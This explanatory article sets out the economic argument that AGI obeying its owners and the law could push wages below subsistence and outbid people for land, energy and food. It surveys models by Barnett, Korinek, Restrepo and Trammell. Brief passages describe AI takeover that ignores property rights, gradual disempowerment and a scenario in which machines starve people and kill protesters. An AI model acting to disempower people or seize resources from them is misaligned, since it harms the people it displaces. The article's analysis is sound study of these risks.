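# How aligned AI could outcompete people for resources and leave them in poverty

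## What the argument claims

The argument, which comes mainly from economics, holds that AI systems could obey their owners and the law and still leave most people too poor to buy food, shelter and other necessities. People would no longer be able to earn a living by working, while machines and their owners would outbid everyone else for land, energy and food. These systems would be aligned in the narrow sense that they try to do what their owners or operators want. Many other accounts of AI catastrophe begin with a failure of alignment, in which a system deceives its makers, escapes their control or seizes power. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) defines as technology able to replace human workers in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones that arise in the economy.

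Suppose that such technology exists, and consider a family of four in a rented apartment. One parent used to keep the books for small firms and the other drove a delivery van. Software now keeps the same books for a few cents, and the vans drive themselves. Both parents still find work, since there is always some job to do at a low enough wage, but no employer will pay them more than a machine costs for the same job, say a dollar an hour. Together they work a hundred hours a week and bring home $100. The apartment costs $300 a week and groceries cost $150, both more than last year, because a computing company wants the building's site and the nearest farms have leased half their fields for solar panels. The family owns no land or shares and has spent its savings, and the state pays no benefits. At the end of the month the landlord's AI sends a lawful eviction notice, and the grocer's AI declines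 the family's card. The figures are invented, but this outcome could happen without any malfunction or crime, with every AI doing what its owner asked.

This outcome does require some force, or at least the threat of it. Writers who say it involves no violent act mean that nobody kills, robs or defrauds people, and that no AI breaks into a bank account or takes over a weapon. The law still protects property. A court can order a family out of a home it can't pay for, officers can remove them if they refuse to go, and a guard can stop a hungry person from walking out of a shop with bread. All of this already happens to people who cannot pay, and the argument extends it to most of the population. Laws against murder and theft would therefore not prevent the outcome, and neither would training an AI never to attack anyone.

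The poverty argument assumes that everyone, including the AIs, follows the rules. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of policies for an automated economy, points out that a human economy and an AI economy sharing a finite planet could come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, and that a sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property rights. That would be a takeover, which is a different danger from the one this argument describes.

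### The five steps

Laid out as a chain, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI does all work more cheaply than people do.
2. Wages fall below the cost of living.
3. Machines, or the firms that run them, bid up the price of necessities.
4. Most people own too little to live on.
5. Nobody with resources supports them.

A simple comparison shows how the steps fit together. A household is destitute when

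wages + income from property + support from others < cost of necessities.

For the family in the apartment, the left side is 100 + 0 + 0 and the right side is 450. Cheap machine labor lowers the wage term, and competition for land and energy raises the cost on the right. The last two steps of the chain keep the other two terms close to zero. The argument depends on these steps as much as on the others, because the family could cover its costs at the same wage if it received $400 a week from either shares or a public benefit.

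The third step answers the objection that if machines make labor cheap, they should make goods cheap too, so a family that could rent a home and eat for $80 a week would get by on $100. It is uncertain whether prices would fall that far. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical model of automation, starts from the observation that AI can cut the cost of software, design and manufacturing while land, good locations and energy connections stay fixed in supply or grow slowly. In the model, money could stop mattering or the price of scarce things could explode, as people variously predict, but it is also possible that little changes. The outcome depends on what people spend on the automated goods and how far capacity can expand.

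Some economists accept the argument's first steps but reject its conclusion. Barnett thinks it highly plausible that wages will eventually fall below what a person needs to survive, but adds that people could still live well on dividends, government welfare or charity, and explicitly declines to predict starvation. Wages are only one source of income, so it is a mistake to quote this forecast as a prediction of mass poverty.

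Poverty also differs from loss of influence, though the two often appear together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any meaningful say over civilization's direction. The five steps instead lead to people being unable to afford food, which could in principle happen even in a country whose citizens still vote.

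### The economic terms

A *wage* is what an employer, such as a bakery, pays a worker for a day's work. Suppose three bakers sharing one oven make bread worth $600 a day, after the cost of flour, and a fourth would raise the total to $720. The fourth baker's *marginal product*, the extra output from adding one more worker, is $120 a day. The owner gains by hiring the fourth baker only if the wage is below $120. Where many employers compete for the same workers, wages end up near the marginal product.

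If a machine can do a baker's job for $8 a day, including electricity, repairs and the cost of buying it, no bakery will pay a person more than $8 for the same work. Bakeries will also keep adding machines as long as one more brings in over $8 a day, so the marginal product of a baker, human or mechanical, falls toward $8. More generally, the economist Anton Korinek (2021) explains that if machines can replace labor, the cost of using them sets the competitive wage, which may be less than a person needs to live.

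*Profit* is what the bakery's owner keeps after paying for flour, wages, premises and loans. In economics, *rent* is the income from owning a *fixed factor*, something that production needs and that investment cannot increase. The land under the bakery is a fixed factor, but its ovens are not, because a factory can build more of them. Land near the town square is limited, so when the town grows, the landowner can charge more without having done anything. A tenant's monthly payment is only partly rent in this sense, because some of it pays for the building, which somebody had to put up, and the rest pays for the location. Korinek argues that if output rises while wages fall, somebody else must be collecting the difference, most likely the owners of whatever is scarce and still needed.

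The *labor share* is the part of national income that goes to workers. In the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). Most economists who model full automation expect it to fall steeply, but pay can still rise if total income grows enough, so the labor share alone doesn't determine whether workers can afford food. For example, if an economy's income grows from 100 to 1,000 while the labor share drops from 60% to 10%, workers' total pay rises from 60 to 100. If the share drops to 1% instead, their pay falls to 10.

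A *subsistence wage* is the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive, well below the official poverty line of a rich country. In a *Malthusian* economy, named after Thomas Malthus, population growth pushes wages down to that level. In a village with a fixed area of fields, for example, more children survive after some good harvests, and a generation later more people work the same land. Each extra worker adds less grain than the one before, so the wage falls until families can barely feed themselves. If it falls further, people die or have fewer children, labor becomes scarce, and the wage recovers, which sets a floor under human wages.

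Barnett notes that the world economy behaved roughly like this for thousands of years, until innovation began to outpace population growth after the Industrial Revolution. AGI could bring the pattern back with a different wage floor, because machines can also multiply and also need resources to keep running. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek writes in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. If a machine can keep working on less than it takes to feed a person, the growing number of machines can push wages below what a person needs to live, and the supply of labor will not shrink to raise them again.

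### Three versions

Writers who make this argument do not all have the same future in mind, and the differences affect who could prevent the outcome.

In the most familiar version, the machines are owner-aligned, meaning each AI serves only the person or firm that owns it. The owners grow very rich. Growiec and colleagues explain why the gains would be so unequal without some policy to spread them. The ability to work is distributed fairly evenly, since everybody has exactly one brain, but people can accumulate capital without limit and pass it on to their children. Once income comes from capital alone, it goes to those who hold capital, such as the owners of AI companies and data centers.

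The third step is this version's weak point, because a few thousand billionaires would eat too little to raise the price of food much. The price would rise if they put their wealth into more machines, which need the land and energy that people also need. But this version leaves identifiable people in charge, who could feed everyone else at little cost to themselves. The outcome then depends largely on whether they would choose to, or whether a government could make them.

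Other writers imagine law-abiding independent AI, which has its own aims and resources but respects property and contracts. It has no owner to obey, so it counts as aligned only in the loose sense that it follows the rules. Growiec and colleagues describe a dual economy in which people and AI accumulate capital side by side. Neither side takes anything from the other, but AI's capital grows faster, so the human share of the world's capital shrinks toward zero.

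*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, describes one way AI systems could come to own property. It recommends "A-corps", legal entities through which AI systems would act, and concedes that successful ones would accumulate resources and that rampant inequality could follow. Its answer is redistribution, either to people who lose their jobs or to everyone, which relies on humans keeping the power to vote and to regulate AI. This responds to the fifth step of the chain but does not rebut the first four. It matters little to a family without income whether the gains go to AI systems or to other people. Growiec and colleagues similarly observe that inequality among a country's residents is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI collect the gains.

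In the remaining version, each AI serves its owner faithfully and the owners need not be greedy, yet the economy as a whole drifts away from human needs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, sketches such a process. Well-meaning people set up automated corporations to make finance or supply chains more transparent and efficient. Similar corporations later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply one another with raw materials. Eventually the automated firms can keep an economy running and growing without any human workers or customers, and people lose the bargaining power that comes from having something to trade. No single person or institution decided on this, so nobody in particular is responsible for stopping it. Goodwill is less of a safeguard here than in the version with rich owners, because acting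 on it is a competitive disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their positions to those who do not.

### Where the argument came from

Robin Hanson's *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001) traces the worry about wages to the economist David Ricardo, writing in 1821. In Hanson's model, computers raise wages at first, while they do a few jobs and make the remaining human ones more valuable, but lower them once they do most jobs. Hanson concluded that wages might well fall below human subsistence, but also that people could grow rapidly richer if they kept a constant fraction of the world's capital. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014). As the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17* summarize it, in a world of cheap machine workers and well-protected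 property, human labor earns about what its substitutes cost and capital earns everything else. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, added competition for resources by modeling people and machines as two populations that live off the same fixed supplies. In 2021 Critch wrote short fictional scenarios about the drifting economy, which started a dispute over whether the AI in them counted as aligned. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues widened the subject from the economy to culture and the state, under the name "gradual disempowerment", meaning people's step-by-step loss of influence without a sudden takeover. The idea has since reached a general audience through an October 2026 CBS News report, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest*.

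## How wages could fall below the cost of living

A single equation covers the first two steps of the chain, from cheap machine work to wages too low to live on. Barnett used it in January 2025 to describe how much an economy produces:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is total output, L is labor, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land, which stands for all fixed factors. A is the level of technology. If A doubles, the same workers, machines and land produce twice as much. The exponents a, b and c measure how much each input matters. They add up to 1 because copying the whole Earth, with every worker, tool and field, would exactly double output. Economists call this *constant returns to scale*. In practice nobody can copy the land, so doubling only the workers and machines less than doubles output.

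In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labor, which follows from the equation:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the wage falls when labor grows and everything else stays the same. More capital or better technology raises the wage.

The most important step in the argument is counting AGI as labor. Earlier machines counted as capital (K). A power loom needed somebody to run it, so more looms made an hour of human work more valuable. An AGI that can do every job a person can adds to output as another worker would, so building a billion of them is like adding a billion people to the workforce. Barnett thinks the number of AGIs could grow much faster than the roads, factories and other equipment they would work with. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network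 would require vast planning and slow permitting.

### A worked example

Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. These values are invented, though 0.6 is close to labor's present share of income. The table shows what happens when AGI multiplies the workforce by 100.

| What grows | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labor × 100 | × 16 | falls 84% |
| Labor and capital × 100 | × 63 | falls 37% |
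| Labor and capital × 100, technology × 1.6 | × 100 | unchanged |

In the top row, each worker, human or artificial, has a hundredth of the equipment and land that workers had before, so the wage is multiplied by 100^(−0.4), or about 0.16. In the middle row, each worker has as much equipment as before and only land is short, so the factor is 100^(−0.1), or about 0.63. Making technology about 1.6 times as productive would cancel that loss. To hold wages steady in this example, technology has to improve about a tenth as fast as labor and capital grow, so if they grow by 10% a year, it has to improve by about 1% a year.

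The result therefore depends on how heavily production relies on the scarce input and on how long technology keeps improving. If land's exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.1, multiplying labor and capital by 100 would cut the wage by 75%, and technology would have to improve fourfold to offset the cut.

Wages can also fall a long way and still remain well above subsistence. If a worker earns $60,000 a year and bare survival costs $1,000, the wage falls to about $38,000 in the middle row and about $9,500 in the top row. With no change in technology, labor would have to grow about 28,000-fold to push the wage down to $1,000 if capital stayed fixed. If capital grew at the same rate as labor, both would have to grow by a factor of about 6 × 10^17, which would take more than 150 years even at 30% a year. On these numbers, scarce land would take a very long time to make wages unlivable. Wages would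 reach that point sooner if land and energy matter more than the example assumes, or if capital lags far behind the number of machines.

These wages are measured in goods in general, and they do worse when measured in land. In every row of the table, a day's pay rents only a hundredth as much land as before, however good the technology, because rents rise along with output. This loss matters for whether people can afford food and housing, the third step of the chain.

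### How long technology could hold wages up

Barnett thinks wages could keep rising for many years after companies start using AGI widely, because technology would still be far from its physical limits and a larger population of people and AGIs would make discoveries faster. But he expects discoveries to run out eventually. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so growth must stop at some point.

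Once it does, each added AGI lowers the wage slightly, until the wage equals the cost of running an AGI, which is mostly energy. People get tired, lose concentration and forget things, so an AGI without those weaknesses could produce more with the same energy even if its hardware were no more efficient than a brain. Wages could then settle below the cost of the food a person needs.

The calculation about atoms shows that growth can't last forever, but not whether it will end this century or in ten thousand years. A wage crash in the next few decades would more likely come from the other route, in which AGIs multiply faster than the equipment they need. Barnett guesses, without using a formula, that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. These odds are about wages, not welfare, and they allow for laws that protect human jobs,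 customers who prefer people, and a period in which few would trust an AGI to manage a company.

### Wages that rise before they collapse

Barnett's equation treats all work as one thing, so it can't show what happens while machines can do some jobs and not others. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes almost none, while walking on two legs over uneven ground takes a lot. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage in one holds back the others.

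Automation raises wages at first, because people move to the tasks that machines can't do, and more machine output comes to depend on their work. Wages fall later, when there are too few of those tasks to employ everyone. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and machines that can do the work of another 900. When machines can do 80% of tasks, keeping pace on the other 20% would take 200 workers, so employers bid up pay. When machines can do 95%, the rest takes only 50 workers. The other 50 must take jobs that machines can also do, for what an employer would pay to use a machine instead. Since all the workers are interchangeable, no employer has to pay any of them more than that. In this example, wages fall to that level once 90% of tasks are automated, even though only people can do the other 10%.

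In one example in the paper, capital is ten times as plentiful as labor. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They start to fall when machines can do around 83% of tasks, and they drop by about 85%.

Investment affects when wages fall, because building more machines makes workers scarce again relative to machines, which raises wages. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and the building of capital, and they simulate four scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow with it. If automation is complete in 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse in this case too, but they start to recover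 around the ninth year, once investors have built enough machines.

Wages can rise forever only if some human tasks are always too complex for machines and the share left to people shrinks slowly enough. With the values used in the simulations, that share can shrink by no more than 18% a year if wages are to keep rising. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, which is plausible because a brain has finite computing capacity, machines will eventually be able to do all of them and wages will collapse no matter how much people save.

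Scarce resources could make wages fall even in the hopeful case, where the tasks that only people can do never run out. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* models this with a fixed factor, such as minerals, whose exponent is 0.1, the same as land's in the worked example. Machines again take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people are no longer scarcer than machines. The shortage of minerals makes further investment unprofitable, so the economy never has enough machines to keep human work in short supply.

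How low wages would go is much less certain. In the basic model, they fall back to the level of an economy with no automation. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economist Philip Trammell objects that this level depends on an arbitrary choice about which features of today's economy to hold constant, and that an equally reasonable choice could give almost any other level. So the model is better evidence that wages could drop suddenly from a peak than that they would drop below subsistence. An 85% fall from $60,000 leaves $9,000, which is severe poverty in a rich country but may still buy enough food.

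### Wages tied to the cost of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) looks at where wages would settle if AGI could do all work and computing power kept growing. It calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as may be true of energy production, food and science. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays the same, as might be true of crafts or hospitality. Over time, computers come to do every kind of bottleneck work, though people can still do some of it alongside them.

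When AI can do a person's job, that person's work is worth the computing power it saves. Suppose that replacing an accountant for a year takes computing power that could otherwise produce $40,000 worth of goods. Competition among employers then pushes the accountant's salary to about $40,000. If the same computing power could produce only $400 worth of goods, the salary would be about $400. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, since otherwise employers would replace them.

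The share of income that goes to workers tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all computers together now perform about 10^21 but could one day reach 10^54. At the higher estimate for a brain, eight billion brains would perform roughly 10^28 operations per second, a negligible fraction of 10^54.

A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income, and Restrepo proves that, under certain assumptions, workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If a small group of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as they did before. In a competitive economy, moving workers around can't raise total output, so they must already be adding at least that much where they are, and their wages match what they add.

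The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also needs land or energy, people in the zone have to pay prices set by the AGI economy for their fields, which they may not be able to afford. Restrepo accepts that the proof then fails, but expects the harm to be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy.

Wages could also fall below today's level without contradicting the theorem, which compares future wages with those in an economy that uses no computing power. Wages can rise above that baseline, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model, and later fall part of the way back. Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly if a shortage of computing power slows automation. If computing power is plentiful and a lack of better algorithms slows automation instead, total wages can drop suddenly when a new algorithm arrives.

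Individual workers can lose income even when total wages rise. A surgeon may earn a high salary because no machine can do the hardest parts of the job. Once a machine can, the salary falls to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work.

### Comparative advantage

A common objection is that people will always have a *comparative advantage* in something. In trade theory, a person has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if the others are better at it.

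Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 1,000 letters or pack 100 boxes, while a person can draft one letter or pack one box. In the time it takes to pack a box, the machine could draft ten letters, but the person could draft only one. The theory of comparative advantage therefore says, correctly, that both sides gain if the person packs boxes. But if an hour of machine time costs 50 cents, the machine can pack a box for half a cent, so nobody will pay the person more than half a cent an hour, which is too little to live on.

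Barnett also replies that comparative advantage implies people can gain by trading but sets no minimum on what they earn. Restrepo adds that the theory does not require each side to do only what it is relatively best at. When a very large economy trades with a very small one, the large one can produce both goods, and its costs set the prices. Similarly, machines would do work such as packing boxes even if they were relatively better at other work.

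A better version of the objection is that computing time would not stay cheap. If an hour of computing could be used to discover medicines, using it to pack boxes would be a waste, and people would earn more for packing them. In Restrepo's model, too, wages are high when computing is valuable elsewhere. In a June 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that renting an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. Whether prices stay high depends on how quickly companies can build more chips and power plants, and on whether new uses for computing keep appearing.

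The examples of the letters and boxes also leave out some costs of hiring people. Patel said that future factories and offices may be designed around AIs that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow. Trammell agreed, and explained that one slow or unreliable step can lower the quality of everything that depends on it. A person's work there might be worth less than the cost of the machine time it saves, or nothing at all.

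### When wages need not fall

Caselli and Manning (2017) proved in *Robot Arithmetic* that new technology raises average wages if capital goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have in most data. They assumed constant returns to scale, competitive markets and a constant interest rate. Under these assumptions, at least one kind of worker must gain even if capital goods do not get cheaper, although others may lose. Herbert Simon had reached a simpler version of the result in a 1965 book, according to Digitopoly's *an old result on automation and wages* (2019).

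A simple example is an economy that makes only bread. It produces 100 loaves a day, of which 60 go to workers and 40 to the owners of the ovens. A better recipe raises output to 120 with the same workers and ovens. The owners can't keep the extra 20 loaves, because if ovens became more profitable than other investments, savers would build more of them until the profit returned to normal. Nobody can build more workers, so the extra loaves go to them, raising their wages to 80 loaves a day.

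With AGI, somebody can build more workers. Caselli and Manning write that if robots were identical to people, wages would eventually fall to zero, but so would the prices of all goods, resulting in total abundance. They add that their method, which compares one settled economy with another, can't describe the path to that point. They also name an exception closer to Barnett's argument, in which robots need a rare mineral and its owners could receive the gains instead of the workers. The result also depends on an assumption about interest rates. In a comment on the Digitopoly post, the economist Ben Moll said that a project with Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo overturns the result by assuming that savers don't supply unlimited capital at the same rate of return. Owners of capital can then keep part of the gain.

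Trammell's post covers the case the theorem leaves out, in which machines can produce everything people consume. In nearly all models of this case, output rises sharply while labor's share of it shrinks, so wages could rise or fall. The table gives the result for a very large stock of machines, assuming no change in the technology that makes workers themselves more productive.

| If workers and machines both double, output | Machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people | Machines are perfect substitutes |
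|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | unclear | wages fall |
| exactly doubles | wages rise | wages level off, higher or lower than today |
| more than doubles | wages rise | wages rise |

Wages clearly fall in only one of the six cases, when machines replace people perfectly and something such as land is too scarce to keep up. Trammell argues that if a kilowatt-hour of electricity could do a day's work, it would be worth about as much as a day's work, and power companies would charge accordingly. This is a reply to the many people who think cheap robots are enough to lower wages, because no one would pay a decent wage if a robot could do the same job for a kilowatt-hour. Anyone who assumes that machine labor will cost a few cents faces the same problem and has to explain why the price would be so low. A shortage of land could explain it, for example, by making each extra worker, human or machine,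 less useful.

Wages can also fall without any shortage. The table treats all capital alike, but some capital helps people work, such as offices, vans and hand tools, while some operates without them. If fully automated factories become far more profitable, investors will stop paying for offices and vans. Workers with fewer and older tools produce less, and in Trammell's example their wages fall toward zero. Better technology for human workers can prevent this. If capital earns a third of the income in the part of the economy where people work, wages in the example don't fall as long as that technology improves at least half as fast as the technology for automated factories.

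In the comments on their posts, Trammell and Barnett agreed about the conditions under which wages would fall, but not about how likely those conditions are. Barnett considers them fairly plausible. Trammell worries more about investors abandoning the tools people use than about scarce resources. He expects scarce resources to have only a weak effect while the economy resembles today's, because their owners now receive a small part of total income. But that small share is poor evidence about an economy with 100 times as many workers, which would not resemble today's. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey by Trammell and Korinek, also concludes that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical progress.

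### Work that buyers want a person to do

All of these models apply less well if customers care whether a person does the work. Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that some goods and services are worth more because a person is involved, and calls this part of the economy the *relational sector*. It includes ballet and live music, but could also include some of a doctor's work. Software might take over the paperwork, phone calls and test results, and patients might still pay extra for a human doctor to explain the diagnosis and comfort them. Restrepo's limit on wages would not apply to such work, because it assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, but in Imas's examples the human is part of what the customer is buying.

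Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they offered much more if they believed a person had made it than if they believed an AI had. When there were 500 copies, bids for the human-made print dropped a lot, while bids for the AI-made one stayed the same. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist, which mass production weakens. The experiment shows that a preference for human-made work exists, but not how many people could earn a living from it. If the extra value depends on having the only copy, an artist has to keep making new work for individual buyers, which most jobs don't involve.

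Trammell doubts that human services would take a large share of spending, and gives the example of an economist in medieval Mongolia who might have predicted that once machines made horses, yogurt and tents plentiful, people would spend nearly all their money on singers. Instead, inventors came up with thousands of new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Automated industries could keep inventing goods in the same way. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* also argues that labor's share will probably approach zero, and adds that if it doesn't, the reason may be a few top entertainers whose earnings do little for typical workers.

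A barista and a singer can pay each other, but both also buy food, electricity and medicine from automated companies, which don't buy lattes or songs. Patel raised this as a reason to expect the human part of the economy to shrink relative to the rest. Money would have to flow back to people in some other way, such as through shares they own or rich customers. Patel and Trammell also noted that some of the richest people prefer to reinvest their wealth instead of spending it on services, and such people are likely to hold more and more of the total.

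Imas replied that nobody has the data to settle the matter, because economists haven't measured how much more people would pay to keep a human in most jobs. Society could also reserve jobs such as judge or priest for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines could do everything. Trammell expects most such rules to be temporary, since places that let AI do the work would tend to outcompete those that don't.

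### The comparison with horses

People who expect wages to collapse often cite horses as a precedent. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. The country's human population grew from about 100 million to about 180 million over the same period. The engines that replaced horses made human work more valuable, because people had to drive the trucks and tractors.

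The history of horses fits Korinek and Suh's model well. The number of horses grew for decades after the first railroads opened, because horses hauled freight to and from the stations. Trucks and tractors replaced horses once they could do the remaining jobs too. This history also shows the weakness of comparative advantage, since a farmer with a tractor in 1940 could still find work for a horse, but often not enough to pay for its hay.

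Simon thought the comparison between workers and horses was misleading because, as Digitopoly explains, the number of horses soon fell when demand for them fell, but the number of people does not respond in that way. This also means that when demand for people's work falls, the whole adjustment has to come through lower wages. Simon was optimistic about wages because labor was the one input that nobody could manufacture, which would no longer be true with AGI.

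Imas argues that people differ from horses because customers sometimes care whether a person serves them, whereas they never cared whether a horse pulled the cart. Horses provide a rough test of this idea, because some people want the animal itself. The US horse population has recovered to nearly 7 million, about a quarter of its peak, and most of these horses are for riding, racing and company. Their owners pay for the hay with money they earn elsewhere. People who kept their jobs because customers liked being served by a human would likewise depend on those customers having some other source of income.

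## How machines could bid land, energy and food away from people

Machines can lower wages by competing with people for work, and raise the cost of living by using some of the same resources. In a 2018 model of this overlap, Korinek describes both people and machines as entities that absorb resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and that supply work in return. Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects people invest in.

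The simplest version of the model has a single good, which people eat and machines run on, as if corn were both food and fuel:

Y = T^α × (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Y is total output and T is a fixed factor such as land. L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, and A_h and A_m measure how much work each person or machine does. In a competitive market, landowners receive a share α of output and the rest pays for work. Human and machine work are added together inside the brackets, so machines can fully replace people. Each person needs an amount s_h of the good to stay alive. Each machine needs s_m for upkeep, which covers energy, repairs and replacement when it wears out.

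If N stands for all the work inside the brackets, one more machine adds this much to output:

(1−α) × A_m × (T/N)^α

As long as this exceeds s_m, somebody can profit by adding a machine. Each new machine increases N while the land stays the same, so the next one adds less. The number of machines stops growing when one more adds exactly s_m, and from then on machines earn only their upkeep. A person does A_h/A_m times as much work as a machine and earns in proportion:

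human wage = s_m × A_h / A_m

This formula doesn't include the amount of land or the size of the population. A country that starts out rich therefore ends up with the same wage as one that starts out poor, though it may take much longer to get there. The wage ends below subsistence if, per unit of work, keeping a machine running costs less than keeping a person alive.

### A worked example

Some made-up values show how large the effects can be. People and machines are counted in millions, and one unit of output keeps a million people alive for a year. The economy has a million people and one unit of land, and T, L_h, A_h and s_h all equal 1. Landowners receive 30% of output (α = 0.3). A machine does ten times as much work as a person (A_m = 10) on half the resources (s_m = 0.5).

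| | Before machines | Once machines stop multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Machines per person | 0 | 661 |
| Total output | 1 | 472 |
| Machine upkeep | 0 | 331 |
| Land rent | 0.3 | 142 |
| Wage, as a share of subsistence | 0.7 | 0.05 |

Before the machines arrive, the economy produces just enough to keep everybody alive. People without land already need a share of the rent, because their wage covers only 70% of what they need to survive. Afterwards, output is 472 times as large, but the wage covers only 5% of that need. Landowners are rich, while people who own nothing and receive no help starve. The rent alone could keep the population alive 142 times over, and making up the gap between the wage and subsistence for everyone would take about 0.7% of it. If machines later became twice as productive, output would grow about fivefold and the wage would halve.

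The table assumes that landowners spend the rent on themselves. Korinek calls this the human maximum, because people receive everything except the machines' upkeep. It could describe a world where people own all the machines, or one where the machines are free but own nothing, which Korinek calls "emancipated but broke". At the opposite extreme, all the rent pays for more machines. In the example, their number then rises to about 2,170 per person and the wage falls to 0.035. The result is the same whether landowners reinvest all the rent in machines or the machines own the land themselves.

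A 30% share for landowners is far above today's level. Natural resources earn less than 5% of income, and that share has been fairly flat, according to Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), cited by Growiec and colleagues. With a lower share, the final wage in the example is still 0.05, but it takes vastly more machines to reach it.

| Landowners' share of output | Machines per person when growth stops |
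|---|---|
| 30% | 661 |
| 20% | about 105,000 |
| 10% | about 357 billion |

At 5%, the figure is about 4 × 10^24 machines per person, which could not fit on Earth. The equation holds the landowners' share constant however scarce land becomes, which is probably wrong. If other inputs can't easily replace land, the landowners' share rises as machines multiply, and wages fall to their lowest level much sooner.

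Wages would also settle higher if machines stayed expensive to build. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted in 2026), Noah Smith cites a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so Smith infers that something other than energy limits the supply of computing. In Korinek's model, expensive chips raise a machine's upkeep, s_m, because upkeep includes the cost of replacements. If upkeep were 5 instead of 0.5, the wage would end at 0.5 instead of 0.05, which is still too little to live on in this example.

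### When food needs land of its own

In a model with one good, food cannot become more expensive relative to other goods, so all the hunger in the example comes from low wages. As land gets scarce, producers make the good with less land and more machine work, and its price stays at 1 by definition. Real farms can replace land with machine work less easily, because wheat needs sunlight and soil however many robots tend it.

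Suppose instead that feeding the whole population always takes a tenth of the land. The rent on that tenth is 0.03 units before the machines and about 14 afterwards. A benefit of 1 unit per person, once enough to live on, would then cover about 7% of a person's food. Feeding everyone would cost about 10% of the rent, because the food takes up a tenth of the land, so the 0.7% in the worked example is the most optimistic case. Rescuing people would still be affordable, but a cash payment could fail badly if it did not keep up with the price of land.

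A hectare of land can grow food or power AI chips. At average world yields, a hectare of wheat produces about 3.5 tonnes of grain a year, enough calories for about 15 people. In a sunny place, the same hectare covered in solar panels would supply about 100 kilowatts on average, enough to run roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and their cooling. A landowner who wants the highest income will choose the panels if the chips' owners can pay more for the electricity, after the cost of the panels, than the 15 people can pay for the grain. Barnett describes the same competition on a larger scale, where AGIs push up the price of land as their number grows.

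*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which this process kills most of the remaining people. In one region after another, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. Food supplies shrink, and pollution that harms people but not machines increases. Once farming has stopped worldwide, most of the people still alive die within a few years, mainly from starvation but also from other side effects. Machines also kill some people who protest violently.

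Whether machines would compete with people for farmland depends on where solar panels and robot factories are built first. Trammell and Patel expect that land might eventually become much more valuable if these facilities spread, but they note that the median US house price currently buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They also doubt that the very rich would bid for ordinary homes. A quadrillionaire might want the world's most beautiful beach, but not a modest house near Kansas City, which is useless for making computers or energy. Shelter could therefore stay cheap in many places even if some land became very expensive.

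Energy use is also far from a hard limit. People use less than a thousandth of the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, and solar farms can use deserts where nobody grows food. But this spare capacity could disappear quickly if the machine economy kept doubling. If machines covered 1% of the world's land and that area doubled every two years, they would cover all of it in about 13 years. Prices could rise too late to give people much warning, because most of the cheap land would still be unused a few years before it ran out.

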